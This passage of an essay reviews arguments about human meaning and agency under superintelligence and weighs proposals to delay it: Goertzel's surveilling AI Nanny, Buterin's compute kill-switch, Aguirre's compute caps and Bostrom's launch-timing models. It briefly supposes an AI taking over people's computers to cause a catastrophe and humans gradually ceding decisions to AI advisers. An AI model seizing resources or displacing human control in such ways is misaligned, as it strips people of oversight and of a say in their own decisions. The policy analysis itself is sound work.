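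manton (2024), in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, quotes the remark about being the best but is reassured by something else, the belief that there will always be tasks for which only humans are best suited. Amodei does not expect this. In January 2026, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote that "in the end AI will be able to do everything". He still held that purpose does not depend on being the best, and called finding it "a matter of attitude". People could find it in stories and projects that they love, he argued, once society stops tying self-worth to economic value. He warned that society might handle this transition badly. Commentators on his later policy proposals quote him as ranking people's need for meaning, purpose and agency above their need for economic support. In 2024, he had described the economic problem as the harder of the two.

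Amodei is right that being outdone does not make a task worthless, since most amateur musicians keep playing even though others play better. But his comparison with other people leaves out that a machine could work in many places at once. The second-best surgeon in a city still has patients because the best surgeon can only be in one operating theatre at a time. A machine surgeon could be in all of them, which would leave the second-best surgeon with no patients. That is worse than having a superior rival, and Amodei's argument does not address it.

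Amodei also describes a future he would not accept, in which AI systems watch people constantly and tell them exactly what to do and say. People would have a "good" life, but without freedom or any pride in accomplishment. This suggests that he, too, thinks a meaningful life requires people to make their own choices. He differs from the pessimists on how large those choices have to be.

Defenders of Amodei's view often mention chess, which people still play although computers beat them easily. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in *İnsanlık yapay zekâ sonrası yeni anlam kaynakları bulabilecek mi?*, accepts the example but thinks it has limits. He argues that people keep up activities with a social, physical and amateur tradition, but that this does not extend to activities whose meaning came entirely from professional prestige or economic necessity. Frey points out that chess, unlike back-office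 accounting, was always a game. Government is somewhere in between. Debating clubs and model parliaments exist, but much of their appeal may depend on there being a real parliament.

The case that science would survive is stronger. Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* compares a superintelligence to an alien species that lands on Earth already knowing everything people hope to discover. Scientists would have to learn to communicate with the aliens, work out what they know, and argue about what it means, which might take generations. The comparison assumes that people value science as a search for understanding and not just for its useful results, and that they could understand the aliens' knowledge with enough effort. Lederman fears that they could not, in which case they would be left, like Seeker, with only the questions that people can manage.

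### Whether performance is the right measure

The discussion so far has compared people with machines by how well they do things. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to this comparison. In September 2023, she asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could be "superhuman" merely because it solved problems faster. She distinguishes between superhuman speed or accuracy and *being* more than human. On her view, calling such machines superhuman hides what people care about in being human.

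This supports the optimists in one way. If people's worth never depended on how well they perform tasks, better machines cannot take it away. A father comforting his daughter after a funeral would not want a more efficient comforter to take his place. But Vallor's view gives little support to handing over decisions. She worries that talk of superhuman AI encourages people to devalue human agency and autonomy, and handing over decisions would reduce both. Her point also doesn't answer most of the argument from meaning. A machine that felt nothing could still set a country's energy policy, and citizens would have no more say over that policy than if the machine had a rich inner life.

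In *Does meaning require authorship?*, Gervet praises *Machines of Loving Grace* for taking seriously the possibility that AI will drive most of science, the economy and progress. Other optimists assume that people will still do so, as he admits he once did. But for many people, he writes, meaning comes from bringing about results and not just enjoying them. A teacher wants to shape the next generation, and a doctor wants to save lives. People would still have things to do, but the future might no longer depend on them. For Gervet, the remaining disagreement is whether people could still be authors of history or would become "only its audience", and whether being an audience would be enough.

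Bostrom's examples suggest a partial answer. The woman who learns a piece for her father is the author of something, and so is a parent who raises a child with whatever help the machines give. Neither shapes history, but very few people ever have. Gervet's teacher and doctor are harder cases, because they have ordinary jobs and still think of themselves as helping to decide how the future goes. They could lose that sense of themselves even if they kept their relationships and hobbies.

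### New meanings and finished work

In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, David Chapman (2026) argues that the fear of a catastrophic loss of meaning rests on a mistake, because meaning exists only in what is happening here and now. A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn of events that averts an impending doom, and Chapman does not claim to know whether AI will bring one. He thinks people who look for meaning in the future, or in some higher realm, overlook the meanings they already have. If a superintelligence satisfied every desire, people might have nothing left to hope for, but Chapman thinks this could be an improvement because he considers hope a way of avoiding the present.

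He expects people to find different things meaningful, but not to find much less meaning overall. He argues that particular meanings fade all the time and new ones always replace them. For example, public controversies that enraged everyone a few years ago are mostly forgotten now. He also thinks only a minority find their work meaningful. Many others enjoy the company at work more than the tasks, and a much improved form of village life could give them that company without the tedium.

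Chapman's point about work is a useful corrective, since people who write essays about meaning tend to have unusually interesting jobs. His claim that new meanings always appear is weaker. People who lost interest in one public controversy could move on to the next because there was still something for them to argue about and decide. Their experience does not show what would happen if there were nothing left for them to argue about or decide. His advice to live in the present would also make many long projects look like mistakes, including the campaigner's ten years of work against leaded petrol, so it will not reassure anyone who thinks those years were among the best in her life.

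Ginevra Davis proposes a meaning that people would keep even if they never did anything important again. In *The Silicon Man*, published in Arena in March 2026, she starts from Elon Musk's remark that humanity may be a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then is no longer needed. Musk meant this as a worry, but Davis suggests that building superintelligence could be the purpose of the human species, in the same sense that cracking nuts is the purpose of a finch's beak even though nobody designed it.

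Davis recognizes that not every purpose would satisfy people. Robert Nozick imagined people finding out that aliens had bred them for food, which would explain why they exist without giving them a purpose they could embrace. Davis thinks people want the meaning of life to be cosmic in scale, relevant to them personally, and good. Superintelligence would clearly have cosmic effects. It would be personal because developers train today's AI models on an enormous amount of human writing, so a small trace of nearly everyone who has posted online might survive in it. She is least sure that it would be good, and describes building superintelligence as an act of trust.

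The assumption of a friendly superintelligence helps to meet that last requirement, but the proposal still answers a different question. Davis writes about the meaning *of* life, and says that individuals will go on finding their own sources of meaning *in* their lives. She even accepts that people would rightly feel marginalised in a future run by digital minds. Her comparison with immigrants who gave up their old lives for their children shows that the proposal could most benefit people who can look back on a sacrifice they made themselves. A person born two hundred years after the first superintelligence would have inherited the achievement without contributing to it.

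### Lives already built around something else

Most of these writers describe meanings that people *could* have. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, asks whether the people who suffer the loss could make use of them. He is replying to the common argument that people who lose their jobs can find meaning, perhaps better meaning, in family, sport or civic life. The economist Daniel Susskind adds that work seems so important only because people spend most of their lives doing it, so in a society without work they would find meaning in something else.

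Scripter accepts that the connection between work and meaning depends on circumstances, but he thinks this supports the opposite conclusion. Today's workers live in societies that treat having a job as proof of respectability, so losing one can damage a person's standing and sense of self even if she has plenty of hobbies. He calls this the embeddedness of meaning.

He combines it with the claim that activities become meaningful to someone through years of commitment. Scripter borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's term "ground projects" for undertakings that give a person reason to go on living. Suppose self-driving lorries replaced long-haul truckers within a short time. A trucker who had built his identity around life on the road might agree that music is a wonderful source of meaning, but it would not be one for him if he had never played an instrument and did not care to start. Other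 sources of meaning exist, but he may be unable to draw on them, which Scripter calls the accessibility problem.

Speed and scale both make the loss of meaning worse. A "meaning whack" is a person's sudden loss of a source of meaning, and a "meaning wipe" is the loss of a whole kind of source, such as an occupation. A trucker who loses his job in a single bankruptcy can drive for another firm, but one whose occupation has disappeared cannot. Scripter quotes Lederman, who contrasts adjusting to the washing machine, the dishwasher and the air conditioner one by one over a lifetime with going through a century of progress in five years. In *thoughts on machines of loving grace*, candide-guevara (2025) raises a similar concern about Amodei's essay, which concentrates on the outcome and gives less attention to people whose lives the transition disrupts.

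The reply does not depend on a purely subjective theory of meaning, since Scripter allows that a project may also need objective value to give a life meaning. But the reply conflicts with theories on which meaning is simply the good a person brings about. On those theories, a trucker who did as much good in a new role would have lost no meaning, and Scripter takes this as a sign that the theories leave something out.

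This is a strong objection to telling displaced people that there are plenty of other things to do. It has less force against Suits or Bostrom, because Scripter limits it to a transitional period in which many people still have jobs and everyone grew up expecting to need one. He sets aside a world that has long been without work, and agrees that people who had never known work might have nothing to lament. He also doesn't claim that everyone in the transition would suffer. Some people change their identities quickly, some find meaning in the collapse of an old one, and others never recover.

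Scripter is also writing about paid employment, so his reply has to be extended to cover consequential decisions. It extends easily to a mayor or the campaigner against leaded petrol, whose ground projects consist of influencing such decisions. It is harder to extend to someone who votes every few years and rarely thinks about politics in between. Citizens of a democracy might still feel a loss of standing if their votes stopped counting, just as workers do when they lose their jobs, but Scripter's argument does not establish this.

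He is sympathetic to proposals to slow the development and adoption of AI. His reasons support slowing the transition more clearly than refusing it permanently. If the change took several generations, fewer people would have a ground project destroyed halfway through, and those born later could build their lives around what was still available. Slowing down would not answer Hurka's point that achievements which prevent great evils are better than victories in games, because people born after the change would still lack those achievements, whether or not they felt the loss.

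## The case for delay by changing the order in which technologies arrive

Scripter's reasons for a slower transition don't show how anyone could bring one about. If one country stops work on a profitable technology, another may finish it. Nick Bostrom addressed this problem in *Existential Risks* (2002), more than twenty years before *Deep Utopia*, and called his answer differential technological development.

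### Why Bostrom preferred rates and sequences to bans

Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent governments and none can watch every workshop. An imperfect ban is sometimes enough. The ozone layer, for example, can recover even if a few factories go on making the chemicals that destroy it. But Bostrom was also thinking of nanobots, microscopic machines that could copy themselves in the wild, and a single violation of a ban on these could kill everyone.

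He thought people had more power over how fast technologies develop, and potentially over the order in which they arrive, so he wanted to slow down the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible. In nanotechnology, he thought countries should deploy defences before many independent powers can build offensive devices, because a technology that many groups share is extremely hard to contain.

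Bostrom proposed coercion as well as encouragement. He imagined a case in which a laboratory had just built the first general assembler, a device that can make a wide range of objects with atomic precision, and dangerous replicators were much easier to build than defences against them. He thought governments should in that case limit the uses of assemblers, monitor compliance and, as a last resort, use force against a country that refused to join. The limits would last until reliable countermeasures were in place. Later proposals for delaying superintelligence have a similar structure, but it is harder to say what would count as a countermeasure to the loss of meaning.

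### The cost of a gap

Suppose a dangerous technology carries a 2% yearly chance of disaster until somebody deploys a defence against it. If that rate stays constant, the chance of a disaster before then is 1 − e^(−rate × gap), where the gap is the number of years without a defence. This is about 18% for a ten-year gap and about 9.5% for a five-year gap.

Developing the defence five years sooner would have the same benefit as developing the dangerous technology five years later, because either would shorten the gap by five years. If people delayed both by five years, the gap would still be ten years and the chance of disaster still 18%. Slowing all technology equally would therefore postpone this kind of danger without reducing it.

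Bostrom used similar reasoning to argue for getting superintelligence early. He expected it to speed up progress in nanotechnology so much that defences would follow soon after the first dangerous replicators. If this cut the gap in the example from ten years to two, the chance of disaster would fall to about 4%. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, and Bostrom thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually. So differential technological development favours delaying the singularity only if superintelligence is more dangerous than the problems it would solve, or if waiting would make its arrival go better.

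### Wisdom before power

The second belief is the basis for a broader idea, differential intellectual progress, which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two AI risk researchers, proposed in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. Muehlhauser defined it as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". For AI, this would mean advancing work on safety, including its philosophical problems, faster than work on making the systems more capable.

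Brian Tomasik extended the idea to society as a whole in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk. He imagines that people in the Middle Ages had developed technology so fast that they were about to build general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but they would have missed centuries of learning about politics, ethics and cooperation. Tomasik thinks they would have made worse decisions about AI than people would today. He compares a society's development to the growth of crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly.

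If AI arrives when the world economy reaches a certain size, slower growth would help only if people gained more wisdom by that point than they would have with faster growth. Tomasik finds this plausible but uncertain. Prosperity may make people more tolerant and wars less likely, and a bad turn in world politics could make waiting worse than acting now. He is more confident about advancing the social sciences, philosophical reflection and institutions for international cooperation. He also warns against slowing only the people willing to reflect, because others would then be more likely to build the technology first.

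Tomasik's priority is to reduce suffering, and he does not discuss loss of meaning. But his medieval example suits the argument from meaning better than the gap calculation does. In that calculation, danger accumulates every year until a defence arrives. The loss of meaning that worries Buterin and Danaher comes when people hand over the decisions, so conditions at that moment matter most.

If one country delayed advanced AI for fifteen years but changed nothing else, its ministers would still be unable to tell a good plan from a bad one, and nobody would have worked out how to take a decision back from a machine. Another country might delay for only five years, but use that time to train its legislators to question the machines' plans and to build systems that let them refuse. The second country would probably do better at protecting its citizens' part in consequential decisions, despite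 the shorter delay.

The extra ten years would still benefit people living in the first country. A campaigner could finish getting lead out of petrol, and a mayor could serve out her career. Their grandchildren would not benefit if the handover then happened on the same terms. The length of the gap would matter more if people could later take back their decisions, because the loss would last only until they did. But whether they could take them back would also depend on what they had put in place before the handover.

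Concern about meaning also changes which technologies to speed up. Vaccines and air filters can prevent a pandemic and are important for human survival, but people could have both and still have little control over their future. Someone worried about meaning would also want to advance technologies and institutions that help people understand, make and reverse large decisions.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

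The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed using a machine to enforce a delay. His paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012) responds to Chalmers's list of defeaters by describing how people might deliberately create one. The AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control over many robots. Its goals would prevent it from rapidly increasing its own intelligence.

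The Nanny would hold back superintelligence and dangerous uses of nanotechnology and synthetic biology, while helping people end disease and scarcity. People would have to build it, but it would then do most of the enforcing. The delay would end once people understood how to make the singularity go well. Goertzel suggested requiring the Nanny to give control to a more intelligent AI within two hundred years. He offered this as a possibility to consider, and his reasons concern safety, not the loss of meaning.

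The Nanny would directly address Bostrom's worry about leaks, because very little could escape its surveillance. But it would bring forward much of the loss of meaning, because it would decide every day which technologies humanity may develop, and few decisions matter more. Goertzel included a strong inhibition against doing anything that most people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. This would give people something like a veto, but they would need to understand the Nanny's plans well enough to know when to object. If Danaher is right that agency wastes away without use, two centuries of supervision would prepare people poorly for taking the decisions back. In any case, when Goertzel's time limit expires, control would pass to another machine.

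### Buterin's defensive technologies

Buterin distrusts plans that give a small group extreme power in the hope that they will use it well. In *My techno-optimism*, he presented d/acc as an alternative and acknowledged that its core idea came from the effective altruist literature on differential technology development. He added a preference for technologies that work without a central authority. He wants this approach partly because he objects to living as a pet, an objection he developed in discussing the Culture.

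He divides defensive technologies into four kinds:

- **Physical defence on a large scale** includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail. Buterin mentions Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped Ukraine stay connected during the war.
- **Biological defence** includes air filtering, early detection of epidemics and open-source vaccines that many countries could manufacture locally.
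- **Cyber defence** covers cases where people can easily agree on who the attacker is, such as someone hacking a wallet. One of his examples is a cryptographic proof that lets a person show she is a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen she is.
- **Information defence** covers cases where people disagree about who is misleading whom. Buterin likes Community Notes, a system on Twitter that favours corrections approved by users with different political views.

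Most of these technologies protect people from harm, so their connection with agency is indirect. Buterin illustrates the connection with Switzerland, where mountains make invasion difficult and have helped the country keep a very decentralised government. Where attack is easy, people are more likely to accept a powerful protector, who may then stay in charge permanently. Good defences give people less reason to hand over power to a government or a machine in an emergency.

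*d/acc: one year later* (2025) illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers detect the new virus, and buildings already filter their air heavily. About 60% of people put on masks when a tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough to shrink the epidemic without anyone ordering them to do so. Personal AI assistants recommend safe restaurants, but people's own choices stop the disease. The example shows how a technology could protect people while letting them decide an important outcome.

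The people who would act on d/acc are mainly inventors, funders and users. Buterin admits that his original essay said little about slowing anything, beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He is uneasy about delay because he thinks technological progress has done enormous good, but he found many people more willing to wait than he expected. In nine small online polls, he asked whether people would rather delay highly advanced AI by a decade or let one group have it a decade before anyone else. A majority chose delay in all nine, and by at least two to one in seven. The respondents may not represent the public, and the polls did not offer the option of developing AI with neither a delay nor a monopoly. Still, the results suggest that people can favour delay because they oppose control by one group, even if they are not worried about extinction.

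### Buterin's temporary cut in computing power

The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said that there would be time to build defences if strong AI were fifty years away, but that it might be only three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. In that case, speeding up good technologies would not be enough.

His first answer is legal liability for people who use, provide or develop AI, because it would encourage them to build tools that respond to their users rather than machines that act on their own. He also suggests making the owners of computers liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give a very wide range of people a reason to improve their defences.

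If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that needed new cryptographic signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If any of the three refused to sign, the hardware would stop. Each signature would cover every device, so the signatories could not stop one country's machines and leave another's running. Consumer laptops would be exempt.

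This system would slow very little until a crisis, when it would slow the largest AI systems while people strengthened their defences. Buterin calls such measures "temporary stopgaps" because he expects a task that needs a supercomputer today to be possible on a laptop in about five years. He also argues that a year of urgent work could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

Buterin names human agency as an explicit goal of d/acc. He wants people to be free from interference by others, including superintelligent machines, and to have the knowledge and resources to shape their own lives. He hopes people will eventually become closely integrated with superintelligent machines instead of taking orders from them. This makes his proposal unusually relevant to the argument from meaning, but the pause he proposes is better suited to dangers that have a known defence. Two years might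 be enough to secure hospitals' computers or build vaccine factories, but it is much less likely to be enough for people to learn to judge a superintelligence's plans. The pause would also end after a set time whether or not they had learned to do so.

### Aguirre's gates

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a much longer delay, with governments in charge. He wants to prevent the development of machines that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. Machines that lack at least one of these traits, which he calls Tool AI, could continue to improve under suitable controls. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how much a narrow tool can do. According to Aguirre, it took about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4.

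Aguirre's main tool is a cap on computation. No AI output could depend on more than 10^27 arithmetic operations, including those used in training, and no system could run faster than 10^20 operations per second. A machine running at the maximum speed would take nearly four months to perform 10^27 operations. When Aguirre wrote, no developer had trained a system with that much computation. Companies would have to report any system above 1% of either limit, and chips in large clusters would need regular permission to keep running.

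Aguirre can accept Bostrom's general warning about bans and still think a prohibition on superintelligence would work for a time. Bostrom limited his pessimism to technologies that do not need rare materials or large manufacturing plants, and advanced AI chips need such plants. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of them. Aguirre compares computing power to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and difficult to produce.

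The American government would first ask companies to stop training runs above the cap, then introduce registration and controls on chips. It would negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that would create an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments would also license powerful systems and impose strict liability on developers who combined the three dangerous properties. Under strict liability, a developer is responsible for harm even if nobody can prove it was careless.

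The cap would become less effective as software improved. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI, after five years developers could do with 10^27 operations what previously required about 98 times as many. They could then build the systems the cap was meant to prevent without exceeding it. Aguirre accepts that governments might have to lower the limit or replace it with rules based on what systems can do.

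Most of his reasons concern safety in a broad sense. He fears that companies and countries will race to build superintelligence, start a war over it or lose control of it. But he also describes people giving up control voluntarily. A chief executive whose rivals use AI to make faster decisions adopts an AI adviser, and its advice is consistently good. Eventually she does little except approve its plans. She never chose to give up her role, but she could not compete without the adviser.

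Aguirre thinks people would lose something even in the best outcome, because machines would think, plan and decide for them. He writes, "We would be spoiled, but spoiled children." He also asks whether people under a superintelligence would have a good and meaningful existence, and says they would have little influence over the answer. Loss of agency is one of his reasons for delay. Meaning is a related concern, although he does not develop a theory of it. Tool AI addresses the loss of agency directly, since he wants people to be centrally involved in what these systems do and to make the important decisions themselves.

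His conditions for ending the delay are less protective. *Keep the Future Human* says that people might eventually build more powerful AI, or even let machines run the world, if they become convinced that the machines would do it better and treat them well. They would first need a deep scientific understanding of AI and a global discussion. The proposal's website says more briefly that nobody should build such systems until people can guarantee that the systems are secure.

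A friendly superintelligence could make better decisions, treat people well and be secure, but the argument from meaning would still count against putting it in charge. To meet that objection, the global discussion would have to consider whether people could still live meaningful lives after the handover, as well as whether they would be safe.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing it. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the project has "strong public buy-in". The announcement adds that AI tools could help people flourish and solve pressing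 problems, and it does not recommend stopping AI in general. The Statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition, though in practice enforcement would require governments.

More than 50,000 people had signed the Statement by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, which described them as the broadest group to have signed an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and right. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organisers' polling, 64% agreed with the Statement's position and 5% supported the status quo, which a comment under plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) describes as fast, unregulated development. The result shows support for caution, but it does not show how many respondents were worried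 about losing their say and how many about being killed.

The Statement's preamble mentions both safety and agency. As Mowshowitz quotes it, the concerns include economic obsolescence, disempowerment, losses of freedom, dignity and control, national security risks, and extinction. The signatories were therefore given agency as a reason to sign, although a person could sign for safety alone. The preamble does not mention loss of meaning.

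The condition about safety and control would help with agency if "controllably" meant that ordinary citizens could direct a superintelligence through their governments. It would help much less if only one company or one president could direct it, because a machine that perfectly obeyed its owner could still leave everyone else with no part in important decisions.

Public buy-in comes closer to what the argument from meaning requires, because people would have to agree before anyone built the machine. But the popularity of the Culture among the people Buterin asked suggests that many might agree for the sake of comfort. They would also be agreeing on behalf of people not yet born. To protect those people's part in later decisions, the public would have to insist on keeping the power to refuse or reverse what the machines proposed, rather than just consent once to their arrival.

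## The case against delay

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from old age and illness. If a superintelligence could cure what kills them, delaying it to protect meaning would lead to a great many deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models this objection mathematically and finds that long delays are seldom worthwhile for people alive today.

Buterin takes this objection seriously. In the essay that introduced d/acc, he worried that people who fear technology have overcorrected. He pointed to the long rise in life expectancy and wrote that "the costs of even a decade of delay are incredibly high". He still wants people to be able to pause for a year or two in an emergency, so for him delay is acceptable if they would gain enough by waiting.

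### The comparison with surgery

Some opponents of superintelligence compare building it to Russian roulette, a game nobody has to play. Bostrom instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether to have a risky operation. She could die on the operating table, but without the operation she can expect to live only a few more months. If it succeeds, she would have many more years in better health.

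Bostrom takes a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the impersonal perspective, which also includes everyone who might be born later, for another paper.

He starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence would help doctors keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate the average person would live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

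(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

This is only a break-even point, and Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. The result depends heavily on how much medicine improves. If people gained only 20 years, and so had 60 left instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 33.3%.

### Waiting for a safer launch

People could also launch a superintelligence later, after more research on safety. In this version of the model, about 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, which is the constant rate at which the average person has 40 years left. Meanwhile, researchers reduce the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year. The best time to launch is when another year of deaths would start to outweigh another year of progress on safety. Bostrom's results include these delays:

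| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very quickly, people do not need to wait long, and if it hardly improves, they gain little by waiting.

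Suppose the risk that launching kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. After 9.4 years, it is about 19%. Waiting another year would reduce it by less than two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die that year. According to the model, people should therefore launch despite this nearly one-in-five risk. This conclusion is hard to accept, and it follows from treating human extinction as no worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

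Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future, discounting it by 3% a year. The prospect of living for 1,400 years influences their decision much less. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by only 1% a year, discounting increases the best delay from zero to 29.1 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay returns to zero. So for someone who discounts the future, the expected quality of later life can change the best delay by decades.

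Bostrom's more detailed models include a pause between building a superintelligence and deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers could then test it directly and use it to help with their work. The best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" because, in many cases, he also favours speeding up development before the pause to reach this productive period sooner.

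A late pause might have a similar advantage for meaning, since legislators cannot practise questioning a superintelligence's plans before it exists. But the chief executive in Aguirre's example gradually loses her role to an adviser that need not be a superintelligence. If most people lose control of their decisions this way, a pause at the end would come too late to protect them.

### What a loss of meaning would change

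Bostrom gives each year of life a quality weight, q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. He mainly uses this to represent the hope that life will get better. Someone persuaded by the argument from meaning could use the same formula with a lower q₁. The break-even risk is

1 − (q₀ ÷ q₁) × (40 ÷ 1,400).

Suppose that losing meaning made every later year half as good (an illustrative figure, not Bostrom's). The break-even risk would fall only from 97.1% to 94.3%. People should refuse a risk-free launch only if a later year were worth less than a thirty-fifth of a present one. If medicine added only 20 years, however, halving the value of later years would mean that even a risk-free launch left people worse off. Bostrom's case against delay therefore depends much more on lives becoming extremely long than on meaning being unimportant.

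The formula also assumes that a life's value is the sum of its years' values. This works better for comfort than for meaning. The campaigner's ten years of work against leaded petrol get much of their meaning from how the campaign ended, and another thousand comfortable years might add nothing comparable. Bostrom allows that extra years may matter less to someone who already has many, but he finds that a realistic degree of this effect makes people only somewhat more cautious.

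Jan Kulveit raised a related objection in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that ordinary people have preferences that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as wanting to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that AI could help by explaining things better and perhaps by enhancing people's minds, and that most people already rely on devices they do not understand. His reply partly answers Lederman's fear that he could not follow what the machines were doing. It does not give people back a say in decisions, because people can understand a decision they had no part in.

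### The price of a ten-year delay

A simpler calculation, not in Bostrom's paper, shows how much a delay would have to improve later life. If 170,000 people die every day, about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If that rate stays constant, about 92.8% of people now alive would survive a ten-year delay (e^(−0.0075 × 10)), and the other 7.2%, roughly 600 million people, would die.

Let q be the value of a later year of life, with q = 1 if there is no delay. If we ignore the value of the waiting years themselves, the delay is a net benefit when 0.928 × q is greater than 1, so it has to raise q by about 8%.

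A study that Bostrom cites for another purpose suggests that this is not easy. Researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month. For those patients, eleven healthy months were worth no more than twelve months in their current condition, so excellent health would have raised the value of their time by about 9% at most. If most people felt the same way, keeping a say in energy policy would have to matter to them almost as much as recovering from an illness. The question was about health, though, so this is only indirect evidence about meaning.

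The result also changes with the death rate. At the 2.5% rate in Bostrom's model, only about 78% of people would survive the ten years, and q would have to rise by 28%. The lower rate is more realistic for one decade because so many people are young. It would be too low for a delay of several decades because the group would age.

The calculation leaves out the risk of catastrophe. If ten years of safety research reduced the risk of extinction from 20% to 13%, the lives saved would make up for those lost during the delay, even if the delay did nothing to preserve human meaning. The calculation also leaves out future generations, who could benefit from a better handover without the risk of dying before it happens.

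The argument from meaning also ignores differences between people's lives. Most of the people who died during a delay would be old or ill, while younger and healthier people would enjoy most of the benefits. Bostrom thinks people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch of superintelligence, and that giving their interests extra weight would shorten the best delay. This is awkward for the argument because it probably appeals most to people with influential and interesting jobs, who have less to gain from a quick launch than somebody with cancer.

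A delay would raise q for later generations only if people used the time to prepare for the handover, but differential technological development could at least reduce the number of deaths during the wait. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. They might then postpone the launch for 50 years, with fewer deaths than a ten-year delay would cause at today's death rates. He thinks less advanced AI could produce such a breakthrough, although he finds this more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away. Anyone who wants a long delay for the sake of meaning therefore has a strong reason to advance medicine first.

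### When future generations count

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the accessible universe, so each year of delay means that a great many worthwhile lives never happen. Yet he concluded that utilitarians who count those lives should focus on safety rather than speed.

Suppose a good future would last a billion years, with the same number of people living equally good lives throughout. Waiting one year would lose a billionth of its value, while reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it on average, so it would be worth waiting up to ten million years for that reduction. The deaths of people alive today hardly affect this result, whereas in the 2026 model they are the main harm from waiting.

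In another comment on the 2026 paper, habryka objected to leaving out future people. He argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a very slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and that it can be useful to work out what follows from different theoretical positions. In his reply to Kulveit, he said the person-affecting perspective may be one part of a more plausible view, but that he would not argue it is correct. In 2003, Bostrom had argued that utilitarians with a person-affecting view should accept a modified version of his conclusion about safety.

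The 2003 reasoning could justify a very long delay for the sake of meaning if a permanent loss of meaning were the same kind of disaster as extinction. Bostrom's 2002 definition of an existential risk could cover such a loss, since it includes outcomes that permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, many writers now use that phrase for the value lost through failed or flawed expansion into space, instead of the value lost through delay. A civilisation that filled the galaxy with humans who were well cared for but kept like pets might count as flawed.

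A partial loss of meaning could justify delay, but only if it lasted. In the billion-year example, making every future life 1% less valuable would be as bad as adding one percentage point to the risk of extinction. But Lederman expects children who grow up in the new world to know how to live in it. If he is right, most of the harm would end with the generations who remember the old world, and the lives lost by waiting would be a strong reason not to delay.

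The comparison with extinction is more convincing if the machines' values are locked in and nobody can reverse a decision. Even then, a utilitarian who cares only about happiness would see nothing wrong with a galaxy full of happy humans kept by machines as pets. Delay also could not preserve every source of meaning. The achievements that Hurka ranks highest are those that produce great goods or prevent great evils, and any world that had solved its worst problems would have fewer of them, whether people or machines were in charge.

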